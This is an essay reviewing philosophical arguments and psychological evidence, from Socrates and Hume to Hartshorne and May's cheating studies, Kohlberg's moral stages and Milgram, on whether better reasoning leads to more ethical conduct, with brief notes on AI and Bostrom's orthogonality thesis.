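# Whether greater reasoning ability makes people behave more ethically

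## The question and how it can be tested

Philosophers have argued since antiquity about whether people who reason better also behave better, and since the 1920s psychologists have tried to settle the question with tests and records. Reasoning ability is how well someone draws correct conclusions from information. Researchers measure it with intelligence tests, tests of numeracy (skill with numbers), or puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. Conduct is what a person does. Moral reasoning is figuring out and justifying what one ought to do. Someone can reason well about this and then act otherwise, which psychologists call the judgment–action gap.

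Greater reasoning ability could plausibly make people behave more ethically or less. People who reason well can foresee that a shortcut will hurt someone and notice when they excuse in themselves what they condemn in others, but they can also work out which shortcuts nobody will check.

People now ask this question about artificial intelligence too, because developers train some language models (the systems behind chatbots) to write out long reasoning before they answer, and then give them tasks with little supervision. The answer affects whether developers can expect more capable systems to tend to be safer, or must secure good conduct by other means.

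### What "more ethical" can mean

In the early 1980s the psychologist James Rest proposed that a moral act depends on four separate components, which Narvaez and Rest (1995) later described in a textbook chapter, *Four Components of Acting Morally*. Moral sensitivity is awareness of how one's actions affect other people and of what else one could do. Welfel (1996), in *Psychology's Contribution to Effective Models of Ethics Education in Criminal Justice*, describes it as interpreting the situation as a moral one. Moral judgment is working out which course is right. Moral motivation is wanting to take that course more than one wants other things, and moral character is the persistence to carry it through.

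Suppose a bookkeeper records a customer's payment of an invoice that the customer has already paid. She may not realize that the customer has lost money. She may notice, but decide that careless customers have no claim to a refund. She may think the money should go back, but care more about the quarter's figures. Or she may resolve to return it, but give way when her manager objects. In each case the customer loses the money, and an observer who saw only the ledger could not tell which component had failed.

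Better reasoning should help most with judgment, because judgment requires tracing consequences and catching inconsistencies. It should help somewhat with sensitivity. It takes little inference to see that a punch hurts, but several steps to see who is harmed by a badly sealed storage tank or a misleading pension form. Reasoning probably helps character indirectly, because people who can predict their own weak moments can plan for them, for example by leaving the car at home before a party. It is much harder to say whether reasoning can change what a person wants, and most of the philosophical dispute is about that.

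Each of these skills can be put to bad use. A bookkeeper who is good at finding relevant considerations will also be good at finding the clause in the contract that seems to let her keep the money. If she decides to hide it, she can use foresight to predict which entries an auditor will sample, and a good memory for who knows what to keep her story consistent.

### Whether seeing what is right moves people to do it

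Socrates gives the most optimistic answer. In Plato's *Protagoras* (in a 1924 translation), he and the teacher Protagoras reject the common opinion that a person can know what is best and still do something else, overcome by pleasure or fear. Socrates argues that people call a pleasure bad because disease or poverty follows it, just as they call surgery good because health follows. On this view, good and bad are amounts of pleasure and pain over time, so someone "overcome by pleasure" has accepted a larger evil in exchange for a smaller good. Socrates attributes this to a mistake of measurement. Near pleasures look bigger than distant ones, as near objects do, and a person who had mastered the art of measuring would not make the mistake. He concludes that "no one willingly goes after evil", and that giving in to temptation is ignorance.

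This explains overeating fairly well but fraud less well, because Socrates measures actions by the agent's own pleasure and pain. To apply the argument to ethics, he needs a further premise, which his companions grant, that honourable actions are also good and pleasant for the person who does them. Without that premise, a swindler who profits, feels no guilt and never gets caught has weighed his pleasures and pains correctly.

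The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume thought it was a mistake to see reason as governing conduct. Socrates had complained that most people treat knowledge like a slave, dragged about by other forces. Hume embraced the image in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, writing, "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions." He argued that people reason either to relate ideas to one another, as in mathematics, or to discover causes, and that neither kind of reasoning supplies an impulse to act. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to settle a debt, and if he did not care about the result, the sum would not move him to do anything. Since only an impulse can hold back another impulse, Hume concluded that reason cannot resist a passion.

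Hume still gave reason a substantial role. He thought people lose a desire as soon as they discover that it rests on a false belief (for example, that a fruit tastes good) or that their chosen means will not work. He also explained why thoughtful people seem to be guided by reason. Some desires, such as benevolence, are calm and produce so little sensation that people mistake them for reasoning. On this view, better reasoning improves conduct whenever bad conduct comes from a mistake about the facts. If a person understands the harm they cause and does not mind it, better reasoning only makes them more effective at getting what they want.

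The philosopher Peter Singer argued that reason can do more than that. In *The Expanding Circle*, Singer (1981) compares reasoning to an escalator that a person steps onto for some practical purpose without knowing where it will end. He imagines an early human who takes nuts from others but lets no one take hers. Once the others can ask why, "because I gain by it" will not satisfy them, and she has to offer a reason that anyone in the group could accept, even if she offers it cynically. A warrior may claim a larger share for fighting skill only because he has that skill, but by his own principle he must take less when it fades. Once people have learned to see their own interests as one set among many in the tribe, they can go on to see the tribe as one among many. Singer's historical examples include the French law that confiscated a dead foreigner's property, which the National Assembly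 abolished in 1790 as contrary to human brotherhood.

Singer concedes that Hume was partly right, since people act on reason only when it combines with some desire. He also grants that some cheats and swindlers reason brilliantly. He relies on people's desire to avoid the discomfort of living inconsistently with the principles they profess. He admits that this desire is often weaker than people's older desires to look after themselves and their families, and that they can also relieve the discomfort by adopting a convenient belief. His claim is also difficult to test, because reasoning could widen everybody's concern for others through centuries of public argument without the cleverer people in any one generation being kinder than the rest.

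Jonathan Haidt, an American psychologist, doubted that reasoning produces most moral judgments. In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, Haidt (2001) describes how people respond to a story about an adult brother and sister who sleep together once, with two kinds of contraception and no ill effects. Most immediately say it was wrong. They mention inbreeding, then remember the contraception, or mention emotional damage, which the story rules out. Many end by saying that they cannot explain why it was wrong but know that it was. Haidt infers that people usually have a quick intuition first and then reason like a lawyer building a case for a client. Psychologists use the term "motivated reasoning" for reasoning steered toward a conclusion the person already wants. In one experiment Haidt cites, students with firm views on the death penalty accepted research that supported their views and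 found fault with research that did not.

If this is right, greater reasoning ability mostly gives people better arguments for what they already felt. But an incest taboo is a favourable case for the theory, which Haidt presents as a plausible alternative to be tested further. He accepts that people sometimes reason their way to a judgment, mainly when their first intuition is weak and they have mental capacity to spare, and he thinks philosophers may do so more than most people. He also says that imagining oneself in another person's position can trigger a new intuition that competes with the first.

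His evidence on conduct is perhaps more telling. Patients with damage to the brain area behind the bridge of the nose solve logic problems and hypothetical moral dilemmas normally, yet make disastrous decisions in their own lives. They have lost emotional response. This is good evidence that reasoning is not enough for decent conduct, but it doesn't show how much reasoning adds in people whose emotions are intact.

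The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the most general claim, which is about artificial minds, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He defines intelligence as roughly skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to achieve ends. His orthogonality thesis is that a mind's intelligence puts almost no limit on what it might ultimately want, so a brilliant one could in principle care only about counting the grains of sand on a beach. He allows some exceptions. A very simple system might lack the memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

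Bostrom's thesis resembles Hume's view but does not depend on it. An opponent might say that a sufficiently intelligent being would discover moral truths, and that grasping them would move it to act. Bostrom replies that the being could have other desires strong enough to override that motivation, or could plan superbly while lacking whatever faculty it takes to grasp moral truths fully. The second reply depends heavily on his definition of intelligence, and someone who counts moral understanding as part of intelligence will not accept it. The thesis is about which minds are possible, and Bostrom describes human minds as a small, tight cluster among them. A link between intelligence and good conduct in humans would therefore not refute him, because it might come from something people share, such as a human childhood, that another kind of mind would lack.

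### Reading the numbers

Much of the evidence from humans consists of correlations. A correlation, written *r*, measures how closely two things move together on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation. Correlations between reasoning ability and conduct are often small.

Suppose researchers give 1,000 adults an IQ test and $100 each, and record how much each person passes on to a stranger. The average gift is $50, with a standard deviation of $20. Standard deviation measures spread. When results form the usual bell shape, about two thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the average, which here means between $30 and $70. Test makers scale IQ to have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. If IQ and giving correlate at 0.2, people with an IQ of 115, one standard deviation above average, give 0.2 of a standard deviation more than people with an IQ of 100,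 or about $54 on average instead of $50. Gifts among people with an IQ of 115 still vary almost as widely as in the whole group. About 56 of every 100 people in the upper half of IQ scores give more than the average, compared with about 44 of every 100 in the lower half. This difference is too small to judge an individual by, but it adds up across a whole country.

Small studies cannot estimate a correlation like that precisely. With 50 participants, an observed correlation of 0.2 is compatible with a true value anywhere from slightly below zero to about 0.45. A meta-analysis pools many studies, usually giving larger ones more weight. With 5,000 participants in total, the range could shrink to about 0.17 to 0.23, provided the studies measured much the same thing. Pooling cannot correct a flaw that the studies share, and the pooled figure will be too high if researchers tend to leave disappointing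 results unpublished.

Even a precisely measured correlation between moral reasoning and good behavior does not show that one causes the other. In an example Haidt discusses, a 1980 review found that people who scored higher on measures of moral reasoning also tended to behave better, and some later writers concluded that the reasoning caused the behavior. But the same review found that people with higher IQs tended to be more honest, and IQ also correlates at 0.3 to 0.5 with scores on the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's moral interviews, in which he graded how people justified their choices. Intelligence could therefore be a confounder, a third factor that accounts for some of the link. Haidt suggests that the real source may be self-control, which develops along with the same frontal regions of the brain that make children better at tests.

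Upbringing and income are the most obvious other explanations for a link between test scores and good behaviour. Parents with money and time may raise children who both score higher and stay out of trouble, and a well-paid adult has less reason to keep a lost wallet. Haidt cites a finding that delinquent adolescents score about 8 IQ points below others, roughly half a standard deviation, even after adjusting for social and economic status. That adjustment solves only part of the problem, because cleverer offenders may also be caught less often. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people each include 100 thieves who steal equally often. If the police catch 50 thieves from one group and 30 from the other, conviction records will show 40 per cent fewer thieves in the second group.

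Researchers can compare siblings, who share much of their upbringing, but a clever sibling may still be better at not getting caught. Experimenters who see every act avoid this problem, but they are usually limited to small stakes in an artificial setting. The kind of conduct also matters. Haidt interprets the evidence as showing that moral reasoning scores predict whether people refrain from wrongdoing better than they predict whether people help others.

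The cheapest method is to ask people how they behave, but it is a poor one, partly because people like to look good. When a researcher asked thousands of British blood donors why they had first given, fewer than 2 per cent offered a self-interested reason. Singer uses the survey as evidence of real altruism, but he still allows for people's tendency to overstate theirs. The donors had at least given blood, whereas someone who only claims to be generous offers no such evidence.

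People can also be sincerely wrong about themselves. Haidt describes an experiment in which volunteers took electric shocks, some after swallowing a dummy pill that supposedly caused the same symptoms as a shock. The pill group tolerated four times as much shock, apparently because they blamed the pill for their pounding hearts. Only a quarter of them said so afterwards. The others denied having thought of the pill and made up different explanations.

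Questionnaires pose a further problem in studies of reasoning and ethics, because people who are good at tests can probably also work out which answers look best. People who reflect more may instead judge themselves more harshly, which would bias the results in the opposite direction. Either bias could create or hide a link in the survey results without any difference in how people behave. The alternative is to give people a real opportunity to cheat or help and record what they do when they believe nobody is looking.

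## American schoolchildren given chances to cheat in the 1920s

In the second half of the 1920s, Hugh Hartshorne, a professor of religious education, and Mark May, a psychologist, gave thousands of American schoolchildren chances to cheat and recorded what they did. They called their project the Character Education Inquiry and ran it from Teachers College, Columbia University.

American schools were then working hard to teach virtue. In a dissertation on the Inquiry, Fairchild (2006) describes a donor who offered $20,000 in 1918 for the best method of character education. By the end of the 1920s, most school systems required a character programme. Teachers generally assumed that a child who learned to be honest in class would be honest elsewhere. Edward Thorndike, the psychologist who directed the institute that housed the Inquiry, had claimed in 1911 that people with superior intellects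 had, on average, superior characters.

The main study of dishonesty covered 10,865 pupils in grades three to twelve, aged roughly 8 to 18, many of them in grades five to eight. Each pupil spent about four hours on the tests. Some attended private schools for the rich, and others lived in an orphanage or in crowded immigrant neighbourhoods.

### How the tests worked

Hartshorne and May wanted situations that seemed natural to the children and left no doubt about what each child had done. They first thought of giving neighbouring pupils slightly different versions of a test, so that anyone who copied would copy wrong answers. They gave this up because they could not be sure who had cheated, even with a seating plan.

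Another method worked much better. An examiner took over from the teacher and handed out a test of 120 words. For "astute", a child chose between "rigorous", "shrewd", "unsound", "bony" and "astonished", and wrote the number of the choice in the margin. The examiner collected the papers, and the researchers recorded every answer. At a later session the children got their papers back unmarked, along with an answer key. The examiner left them alone to mark their own work, so a child who had written 1 for "astute" could rub it out and write 2. The researchers compared each paper with their record and counted the changes.

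Other tests set tasks that children were very unlikely to complete honestly. In one, children tried to solve a wooden block puzzle with their eyes shut. The chance of doing this three times in a row was 1 in 4,096, so a child who managed it had almost certainly peeked. To test for stealing, the researchers gave each pupil a numbered box of puzzles that also contained a dime, which seemed to belong to a puzzle the class was not going to do. The pupils carried their boxes to a large container at the front of the room, and the researchers later checked whose dimes were missing. They also asked children whether they had cheated, which gave those who had cheated a chance to lie.

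Clever children could not hide a changed answer any better than the others, because the researchers had a record of the original. But clever children might have been more likely to suspect that their honesty was being tested when a stranger handed out answer keys and then read a newspaper.

### Knowing that cheating is wrong

The researchers also gave children written tests of moral knowledge. In one, the children decided whether it was right, excusable or wrong for a boy called John to cheat so that his class would win a contest. *Testing the Knowledge of Right and Wrong* (Hartshorne and May, 1927) compared their answers with whether they had cheated themselves. Of the 14 children who said John was right, 13 had cheated, but so had 216 (72 per cent) of the 299 who said he was wrong.

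Whole tests predicted cheating little better than this. The researchers gave eight tests, and most had correlations between −0.04 and −0.26 with cheating from the answer key. The correlations are negative because children who knew more tended to cheat less. The strongest correlation was −0.40, for a test called Applications. Children could also cheat by adding work to a speed test when they were supposed to be correcting it, and the correlations for this ran from −0.18 to 0.03. Hartshorne and May called the relation between an individual's moral knowledge and conduct "nearly negligible".

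How much moral knowledge these tests measured is debatable. In one story, Henry sees a bully hit a little boy and knocks the bully down. In one sixth-grade class, 85 per cent of the children thought Henry was right, as did 45 per cent of a class of graduate students in education. The researchers gave full marks only to those who said he was wrong, so a child could lose marks for disagreeing with them about a hard case. The tests also recorded only which answer a child chose. Decades later, Kohlberg graded people's reasons and compared those grades with whether they cheated.

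In their fifth article, Hartshorne and May tried to build a better test of moral knowledge. They took 25 children who had cheated at about three of every four opportunities and 25 who had not cheated on any of ten tests, and picked out the questions that the two groups answered most differently. Scores on those questions separated the groups well, but Hartshorne and May suspected that they were "stacking the deck", since any two groups would answer some questions differently by chance. So they tried the questions on the 25 most honest and 25 most dishonest children out of 500 in a suburb. The difference in scores was now small enough that, by their standard, it could have been chance, although the groups differed enormously in how much they cheated.

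The researchers found a larger gap between two groups of honest children. Those at a private school averaged 24.8 on the selected questions, while those in the suburb averaged 18.8. Background apparently had more to do with a child's answers than honesty did.

The sixth article reports that the correlations were often several times stronger when the researchers compared average scores for whole classes instead of scores for individual children. The table gives the correlations between three of the tests and cheating from the answer key.

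| Test of moral knowledge | Individual children | Class averages | Class averages, adjusted for intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the best response to a situation (16 classes) | −0.18 | −0.80 | −0.73 |
| Judging children who misbehave when provoked (13 classes) | −0.15 | −0.53 | −0.20 |
| Vocabulary (18 classes) | −0.15 | −0.51 | −0.05 |

Hartshorne and May argued that moral knowledge can affect conduct only through the minds of individuals. They found only a weak link between individual pupils' moral knowledge and their conduct, so they thought the link across classes must come from something that improved both the answers and the behaviour of a whole class, such as the teacher, the school or a tradition among the pupils.

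That argument is unconvincing because averaging over a class cancels out much of the difference between individual children, so even a weak effect of knowledge can look strong if some classes know much more than others. Intelligence also seems to account for most of the class-level link in two of the three rows, although all the adjusted figures are unreliable with so few classes.

Their other evidence is better. They chose ten classes with nearly equal average intelligence and compared how much each had cheated on the speed test. The classes' average cheating scores were about two and a half times as spread out as random assignment of children to classes would have made them. So something other than intelligence made some classes cheat more. It could have been the teacher, the other pupils, or the kind of homes the children came from.

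### Whether honesty is a single trait

Hartshorne and May concluded that children do not have a general trait of honesty. A child who cheated in one situation might well behave honestly in another, and they thought conduct was influenced "more by the circumstances that attend the situation than by any mysterious entity" inside the child. They named this the doctrine of specificity. In their view, a child's behaviour depended on the situation, what the child had learned in similar ones, and whether the child realized what the behaviour implied. They therefore advised schools to spend less time urging children to be honest and more time giving them regular practice in situations where they might be tempted.

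If they were right, it makes little sense to ask whether intelligent people are more honest in general. One could only ask whether intelligent people are more honest in particular situations, such as when taking an arithmetic test or handling dimes.

In 1963, the psychologist Roger Burton reanalyzed the Inquiry's data, looking for a general factor, something the different tests had in common. He found some evidence of one, but much of the variation in honesty was specific to particular tests.

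These conclusions are more compatible than they sound. Suppose any two tests of honesty correlate at only 0.2. Whether a child changed answers on a word test is then a poor predictor of whether she will take a dime. But if you average her behaviour over ten such tests, and then over ten different ones, the two averages will correlate at about 0.7, because the effects of each particular situation largely cancel out. Hartshorne and May were right that a single test is a poor guide to what a child will do next, but they went too far in inferring that children have no general tendency to be honest or dishonest.

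This also affects how to read any study that observes conduct only once. In the same example, a single test correlates at about 0.45 with the child's general tendency to be honest. If intelligence correlated at 0.4 with that tendency, it would correlate at only about 0.18 with one test. A study that finds a small correlation could therefore have measured a fairly substantial link badly.

Researchers now tend to accept that both the person and the situation matter. *It's the Situation and Your Disposition* (Markowitz and Levine, 2021) cites evidence for each and argues that their effects may not simply add up. For example, a tempting situation might have a large effect on people already inclined to cheat and hardly any on the rest.

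### Intelligence and the need to cheat

Fairchild reports that the researchers listed a high correlation between intelligence and honesty among their main findings. This may be weaker evidence than it seems that children who reason better behave better, because 22 of the 29 opportunities to cheat that the researchers developed were in classroom work, where a bright child has less reason to cheat.

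Suppose two children are equally willing to cheat on the 120-word test, but one gets 100 answers right and the other gets 50. If each corrects one in five of their mistakes when marking their own paper, the first child changes 4 answers and the second changes 14. The researchers scored how much each child cheated as well as whether they cheated, so the second child would look more than three times as dishonest. The weaker pupil may also be more afraid of a bad mark, which would widen the gap.

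Some of the Inquiry's results fit this explanation. On the speed test, a bright child could add extra work as easily as anyone else, whereas the answer key was little use to a child who already knew the answers. Hartshorne and May believed that a high score on a test of moral knowledge was also a sign of high intelligence, so those scores should predict answer-key cheating better than speed-test cheating, and they mostly did. The Applications test correlated at −0.40 with answer-key cheating and −0.09 with speed-test cheating. This evidence is indirect, since different children took part and the speed-test group took a much shorter version of the moral tests. But the gap remained after correcting for the chance errors in each measure (−0.52 against −0.14).

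Children at the progressive schools in the study also cheated less than those at most of the conventional ones. Perhaps they worried less about marks, but they may also have come from different kinds of families. The researchers found that social and economic background was strongly related to honesty, so it could also explain part of the link between intelligence and honesty.

The most useful comparison is with the Inquiry's tests of generosity and cooperation. In one, each child received a pencil case of ten articles as a present from a friend of the school. The teacher explained that some children elsewhere had no such things, and that anyone who liked could put some or all of the articles in an envelope for them. The children thought they were giving anonymously, but the researchers had marked the articles. Being good at schoolwork does not make it easier to give away a ruler. If intelligence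 made children more considerate in general, brighter children should have stood out here as well.

They did so only slightly. Fairchild reports that intelligence correlated much less with this kind of behaviour than with honesty. School marks predicted it better than intelligence did, perhaps because children who were doing well in class were more willing to do what the teacher suggested.

This fits the idea that able children had less need to cheat, but doesn't prove it. Intelligence might also help people resist temptation without making them more generous, which is close to how Haidt interprets the research on moral reasoning. To separate the two explanations, researchers need a test in which everyone gains equally from cheating, as in later experiments that paid adults to report a number only they could see.

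## Kohlberg's stages of moral reasoning and what people at each stage did

Harvard psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg was more interested in children's reasons than in the answers that Hartshorne and May had recorded. For 12 years, he and his colleagues followed 75 American boys, aged 10 to 16 at the start, and asked them every three years to work through moral dilemmas. In *The Child as a Moral Philosopher*, Kohlberg (1968) sorted their reasoning into six stages and argued that people go through the stages in the same order, although they may stop at any point.

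Kohlberg also thought Hartshorne and May had tested the wrong thing. In *Indoctrination Versus Relativity in Value Education* (1971), he called lists of traits such as honesty and self-control a "bag of virtues". Nearly everyone approves of honesty, he wrote, but what one man calls honesty about his feelings seems insensitive to another. He accepted that people who believe cheating is very bad may cheat anyway, but he expected people who understood the principles of justice to behave better.

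### One dilemma answered at six stages

In Kohlberg's best-known dilemma, a woman is dying of cancer, and a druggist in her town has discovered a drug that might save her. He charges $2,000 for a small dose, ten times what it costs him. Her husband, Heinz, can borrow only about $1,000. The druggist refuses to lower the price or wait for the rest, so Heinz breaks into the shop and steals the drug. Kohlberg asked people whether Heinz should have done that, and why.

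The table gives a reason in favour of the theft at each stage. The stage 1 reason is an example from Crain's *Theories of Development* (1985). Boys in an Atayal village gave the stage 2 reason when Kohlberg told them a similar story about stolen food. The other four are illustrations that fit his definitions.

| Stage | What makes an act right | Why Heinz should steal the drug |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Punishment and obedience | Avoiding punishment and deferring to power | He asked first. |
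| 2. Exchange | Meeting one's own needs, and sometimes other people's | He needs his wife to cook for him. |
| 3. Approval | Pleasing and helping others, and meaning well | A good husband would do it, and people would understand. |
| 4. Law and order | Doing one's duty and maintaining the social order | He has a duty to his wife, though he must accept the punishment. |
| 5. Social contract | Individual rights, and rules that a society has examined and agreed on | Laws exist to protect people, and one that lets her die needs changing. |
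| 6. Universal principles | Principles of justice that one would want everybody to follow | A life outweighs property, and he should do the same for a stranger. |

Kohlberg called stages 1 and 2 preconventional, stages 3 and 4 conventional, and stages 5 and 6 postconventional or principled. A person's stage depends on the reason they give for their verdict, not on the verdict itself. Most children at stage 1 oppose the theft, because Heinz will get punished. Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, point out that a principled reasoner could also oppose it, because it would weaken laws that society depends on.

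People also say they might do what they think is wrong. When pollsters put the dilemma to a representative sample of American adults, 75 per cent said that stealing the drug was wrong, but most said they might do it.

Kohlberg illustrated the sequence with two boys from his study, Tommy and Richard. At 10, Tommy thought it better to save many unimportant people than one important person, because together they would own more furniture (stage 1). At 13, he hesitated over the mercy killing of a sick woman because her husband could not replace her as easily as a pet (stage 2). By 16, he was thinking about the husband's attachment to her (stage 3). Richard said at 16 that killing her would destroy something that came from God (stage 4). At 20, he spoke of the rights that go with being human (stage 5), and at 24 he held that a human life takes precedence over any other value, whoever it belongs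 to (stage 6).

### How researchers score moral reasoning

In Kohlberg's interview, people explain their answers in their own words, and a scorer matches the explanations to the stages. Kohlberg scored each boy in his study separately on 25 aspects of morality, such as the value of life and the motive for obeying rules. Only about half of most people's reasoning fell at a single stage, so a "stage 4 reasoner" is someone who uses stage 4 reasoning more than any other kind. The method is slow, relies on the scorer's judgment, and favours people who can put their reasons into words.

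James Rest, who later proposed the four components of moral action, developed the Defining Issues Test, a questionnaire that avoids some of these problems. It presents six dilemmas, including Heinz's, each followed by 12 statements about what might matter in deciding. People rate how important each statement is and then rank the four most important. The first choice earns four points, the second three, the third two and the fourth one. The main result, the P score, is the percentage of points that go to principled statements. Someone whose first and fourth choices are principled gets 5 of the 10 points for that dilemma, or 50 per cent.

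Because the questionnaire supplies the statements, people need only recognize a good reason, which is easier than producing one. Rest and others found that children generally understood reasoning one stage above their own and preferred it. People may therefore get credit on the questionnaire for reasons they would not have thought of when making their own decisions.

### Why a higher stage might improve conduct

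Some reasons for behaving well apply only in certain situations. A child who refrains from stealing only to avoid punishment has no reason to refrain when nobody is watching. Kohlberg's six-year-old son told him that "it's sort of crazy not to steal if there were no police". Someone who wants approval has no reason to refrain among friends who approve of stealing, and someone who defers to authority has no reason to refrain when an official orders it. A principled reason does not depend on who is present or in charge, so it should apply in more situations.

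In Kohlberg's account of cheating, a pupil who takes a test has implicitly agreed to its rules. One pupil's cheating may not seem to do much harm, but a principled reasoner should see that a rule that applies to everyone applies to them too. Kohlberg compared teaching virtue to drawing out knowledge the learner already has, and like Socrates he believed that people who truly know the good will do it.

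Hume's objection is that reason alone does not motivate people to act. A student might understand that cheating breaks an agreement but want the higher mark more. Kohlberg attached a motive to each stage, from avoiding punishment at stage 1 to avoiding self-condemnation at stage 6, but he could not tell from an interview whether a person would find self-condemnation harder to bear than a bad mark. To find out, researchers had to observe what people did.

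### Cheating and keeping a promise

Fraenkel (1980), in *The Relationship between Moral Thought and Moral Action*, lists five early studies that compared people's stages with their conduct. In one, college students had a chance to cheat on a test, and 11 per cent of the principled students cheated, compared with 42 per cent of the conventional ones. But there were just nine principled students, so the 11 per cent was one person, and the true rate among principled students could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to nearly a half.

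Richard Krebs and Kohlberg gave cheating tests and moral interviews to 100 sixth-graders, aged about 11 or 12. In another study, a university student recruited people through an advertisement, paid them in advance, and gave them a questionnaire to take home with a stamped envelope. She said she trusted them to return it within a week and would probably fail her research course if they did not. The table shows results from both studies and from a student protest at Berkeley. A dash marks a stage with no reported result.

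| What people did | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | Stage 5 | Stage 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sixth-graders who did not cheat | 19% | 36% | 22% | 45% | 80% | – |
| People who returned the questionnaire on time | – | about 30% | about 30% | over 70% | 100% | – |
| Berkeley students who joined the sit-in | – | about 60% | 10% | 10% | 50% | 80% |

The questionnaire study is the most persuasive of these because the participants already had their money, nobody could punish them for keeping it, and being clever did not make it easier to post an envelope. The large difference was between stages 3 and 4, though, so an ordinary sense of duty, without universal principles, seems to have been enough for most people.

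Among the children, honesty did not rise steadily with stage. Those at stage 2 resisted cheating more often than those at stage 3, although the difference could be due to chance in a study of this size. Kohlberg accurately reported that 75 per cent of the children in the first four stages had cheated, against 20 per cent of the principled ones, but combining those stages hides the difference between stages 2 and 3.

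### The sit-in at Berkeley

In the autumn of 1964, students returned to the University of California at Berkeley from civil rights work in the American South, planning to recruit others, and found that new rules banned political activity on campus. After months of argument, students occupied the administration building and the police arrested them en masse. The psychologist Norma Haan and two colleagues saw a chance to study people who act on their beliefs, and they gave moral interviews to more than 200 Berkeley students.

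Kohlberg thought the results fitted his theory well. Students at stages 3 and 4 treated the rules as decisive, and only 10 per cent of them sat in. Students at stage 5 could reason either that people who chose to come to Berkeley had accepted its rules or that the rules violated students' rights, and about half of them sat in. At stage 6, 80 per cent of students sat in.

The stage 2 students do not fit this account well. They were supposed to be reasoning about their own advantage, like a child who returns a favour to get one back, yet about 60 per cent of them risked arrest for a political cause. Fraenkel puts the figure at 80 per cent, the same as at stage 6. On either figure, knowing only that a student had joined the sit-in would not be enough to tell whether the student reasoned at one of the lowest stages or the highest.

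Kohlberg explained that most stage 2 college students had been conventional in high school, then rejected conventional morality before they could tell principled independence from selfishness. He said that all such middle-class students in his long-term studies eventually became principled, which may be true. But his explanation conflicts with his claim in the same paper that people only move forward through the stages, because students who went from stage 3 or 4 in high school to stage 2 in college had moved backward. Either people can move backward, or the interview method wrongly classified a rebellious phase as childish reasoning.

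Kohlberg also responded that protesting, like any act, is neither virtuous nor vicious in itself, but becomes virtuous through the knowledge of the good behind it. This defends the theory, but it makes the claim that people at higher stages behave better partly true by definition. If a stage 6 protester acts virtuously and a stage 2 protester at the same sit-in does not, counting how many people at each stage sat in cannot test the claim.

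Arrests were also an imperfect measure of who was willing to sit in. Haan (1983), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, recalled that some students who had not been arrested complained about the research plan because they had tried to join the sit-in but the police had not let them into the building. *Moral judgment and moral action* (Candee and Kohlberg, 1987) reanalyzed the Berkeley data using the same students and arrests. Rescoring the interviews could change a student's stage, but it could not show who else would have sat in if the police had let them enter.

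### Orders to give electric shocks

Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale, told participants they were helping with a study of learning. Whenever a "learner" made a mistake, an experimenter ordered the participant to give him a stronger electric shock, starting at 15 volts and rising to 450. The learner was working with the experimenter and received no shocks, but participants heard him groan, beg to be let out and scream.

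Kohlberg interviewed some of the undergraduates who had taken part. Of those at stage 6, 75 per cent quit or refused to give shocks, compared with 13 per cent of those at lower stages. The groups were again tiny. Fraenkel counts only six principled people in this study, and 75 per cent of six is not a whole number, so the percentage probably describes an even smaller group, such as three people out of four.

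Fraenkel gives the 13 per cent as the figure for "stage 4 or below", but Kohlberg's wording also covers stage 5. This matters because Kohlberg counted stage 5 as principled and credited its respect for agreements with keeping students from cheating on tests. But he explained that stage 5 gives no clear answer in the experiment, since the learner had volunteered and the participant had agreed to help. Respect for agreements can evidently produce good or bad conduct, depending on what people have agreed to do.

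Milgram's own experiments did not measure moral stage, but they are among the best-known evidence of a gap between moral judgment and action. In the first he published, 26 of 40 participants went all the way to 450 volts. Students and colleagues at Yale had predicted that about 1 per cent would, and 40 psychiatrists had predicted 0.1 per cent. After learning what the experiment was really about, nearly all the obedient participants said they had done something wrong. They may have been judging with hindsight, but many had shown severe distress at the time, including a businessman who muttered "Oh God, let's stop it" and went on obeying.

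Small changes to the situation greatly changed how many participants obeyed. When participants had only to pull a master switch while somebody else delivered the shock, 37 of 40 continued to the end. When they had to press the learner's hand onto a metal plate, 70 per cent defied the experimenter, and when they saw other people refuse, 90 per cent refused too. The participants in these versions probably did not differ much in how well they reasoned about ethics. Seeing somebody else refuse may have shown them that refusing was possible, or made it less embarrassing.

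The psychologist Solomon Asch found a milder form of the gap. He asked people which of three lines matched a fourth, after several people working for him had all given the same wrong answer. Many participants went along with the group. When he interviewed them afterwards, almost all said the honest thing to do was to report what they saw, and none said it had been right to agree with the group. Fraenkel concludes that people can fail to act morally at any stage.

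### What the pooled studies found

The early studies were too small to show how strong the link is. *Bridging Moral Cognition and Moral Action* (Blasi, 1980), the review that Haidt discusses, covered research on how moral reasoning relates to delinquency, honesty, altruism and conformity. Blasi judged that the studies supported Kohlberg's approach overall, with qualifications in each area.

*The Moral Judgment of Juvenile Delinquents* (Stams, Brugman and colleagues, 2006) combined 50 studies that compared young offenders with others of the same age. The offenders reasoned at lower stages, by an average of 0.76 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, about 78 per cent of non-offenders score higher than the average offender.

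Romeral and colleagues later pooled 72 studies of offenders aged 11 to 20 and found a correlation of −0.34. That corresponds to a gap of about 0.7 of a standard deviation when the two groups are equal in size, so the two reviews agree closely. The reviews probably share many studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. But Romeral and colleagues also found a significant link in every subgroup they examined, so no single method or type of offender seems to be responsible for the link.

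The link is weaker when researchers study a wider range of people and conduct. *Association between Moral Reasoning and Moral Behavior* (Wu and Liu, 2014) pooled 50 studies with 16,738 participants. Moral reasoning correlated at 0.24 with ethical behaviour and at −0.19 with unethical behaviour.

Much of the difference between these results and those of the offender studies could come from how researchers choose their samples. A study that compares 100 offenders with 100 non-offenders has a far higher proportion of offenders than an ordinary group of teenagers. If one teenager in 20 were an offender and the gap in moral reasoning were still 0.76 of a standard deviation, the correlation between moral reasoning and offending in a random sample of teenagers would be only about −0.16.

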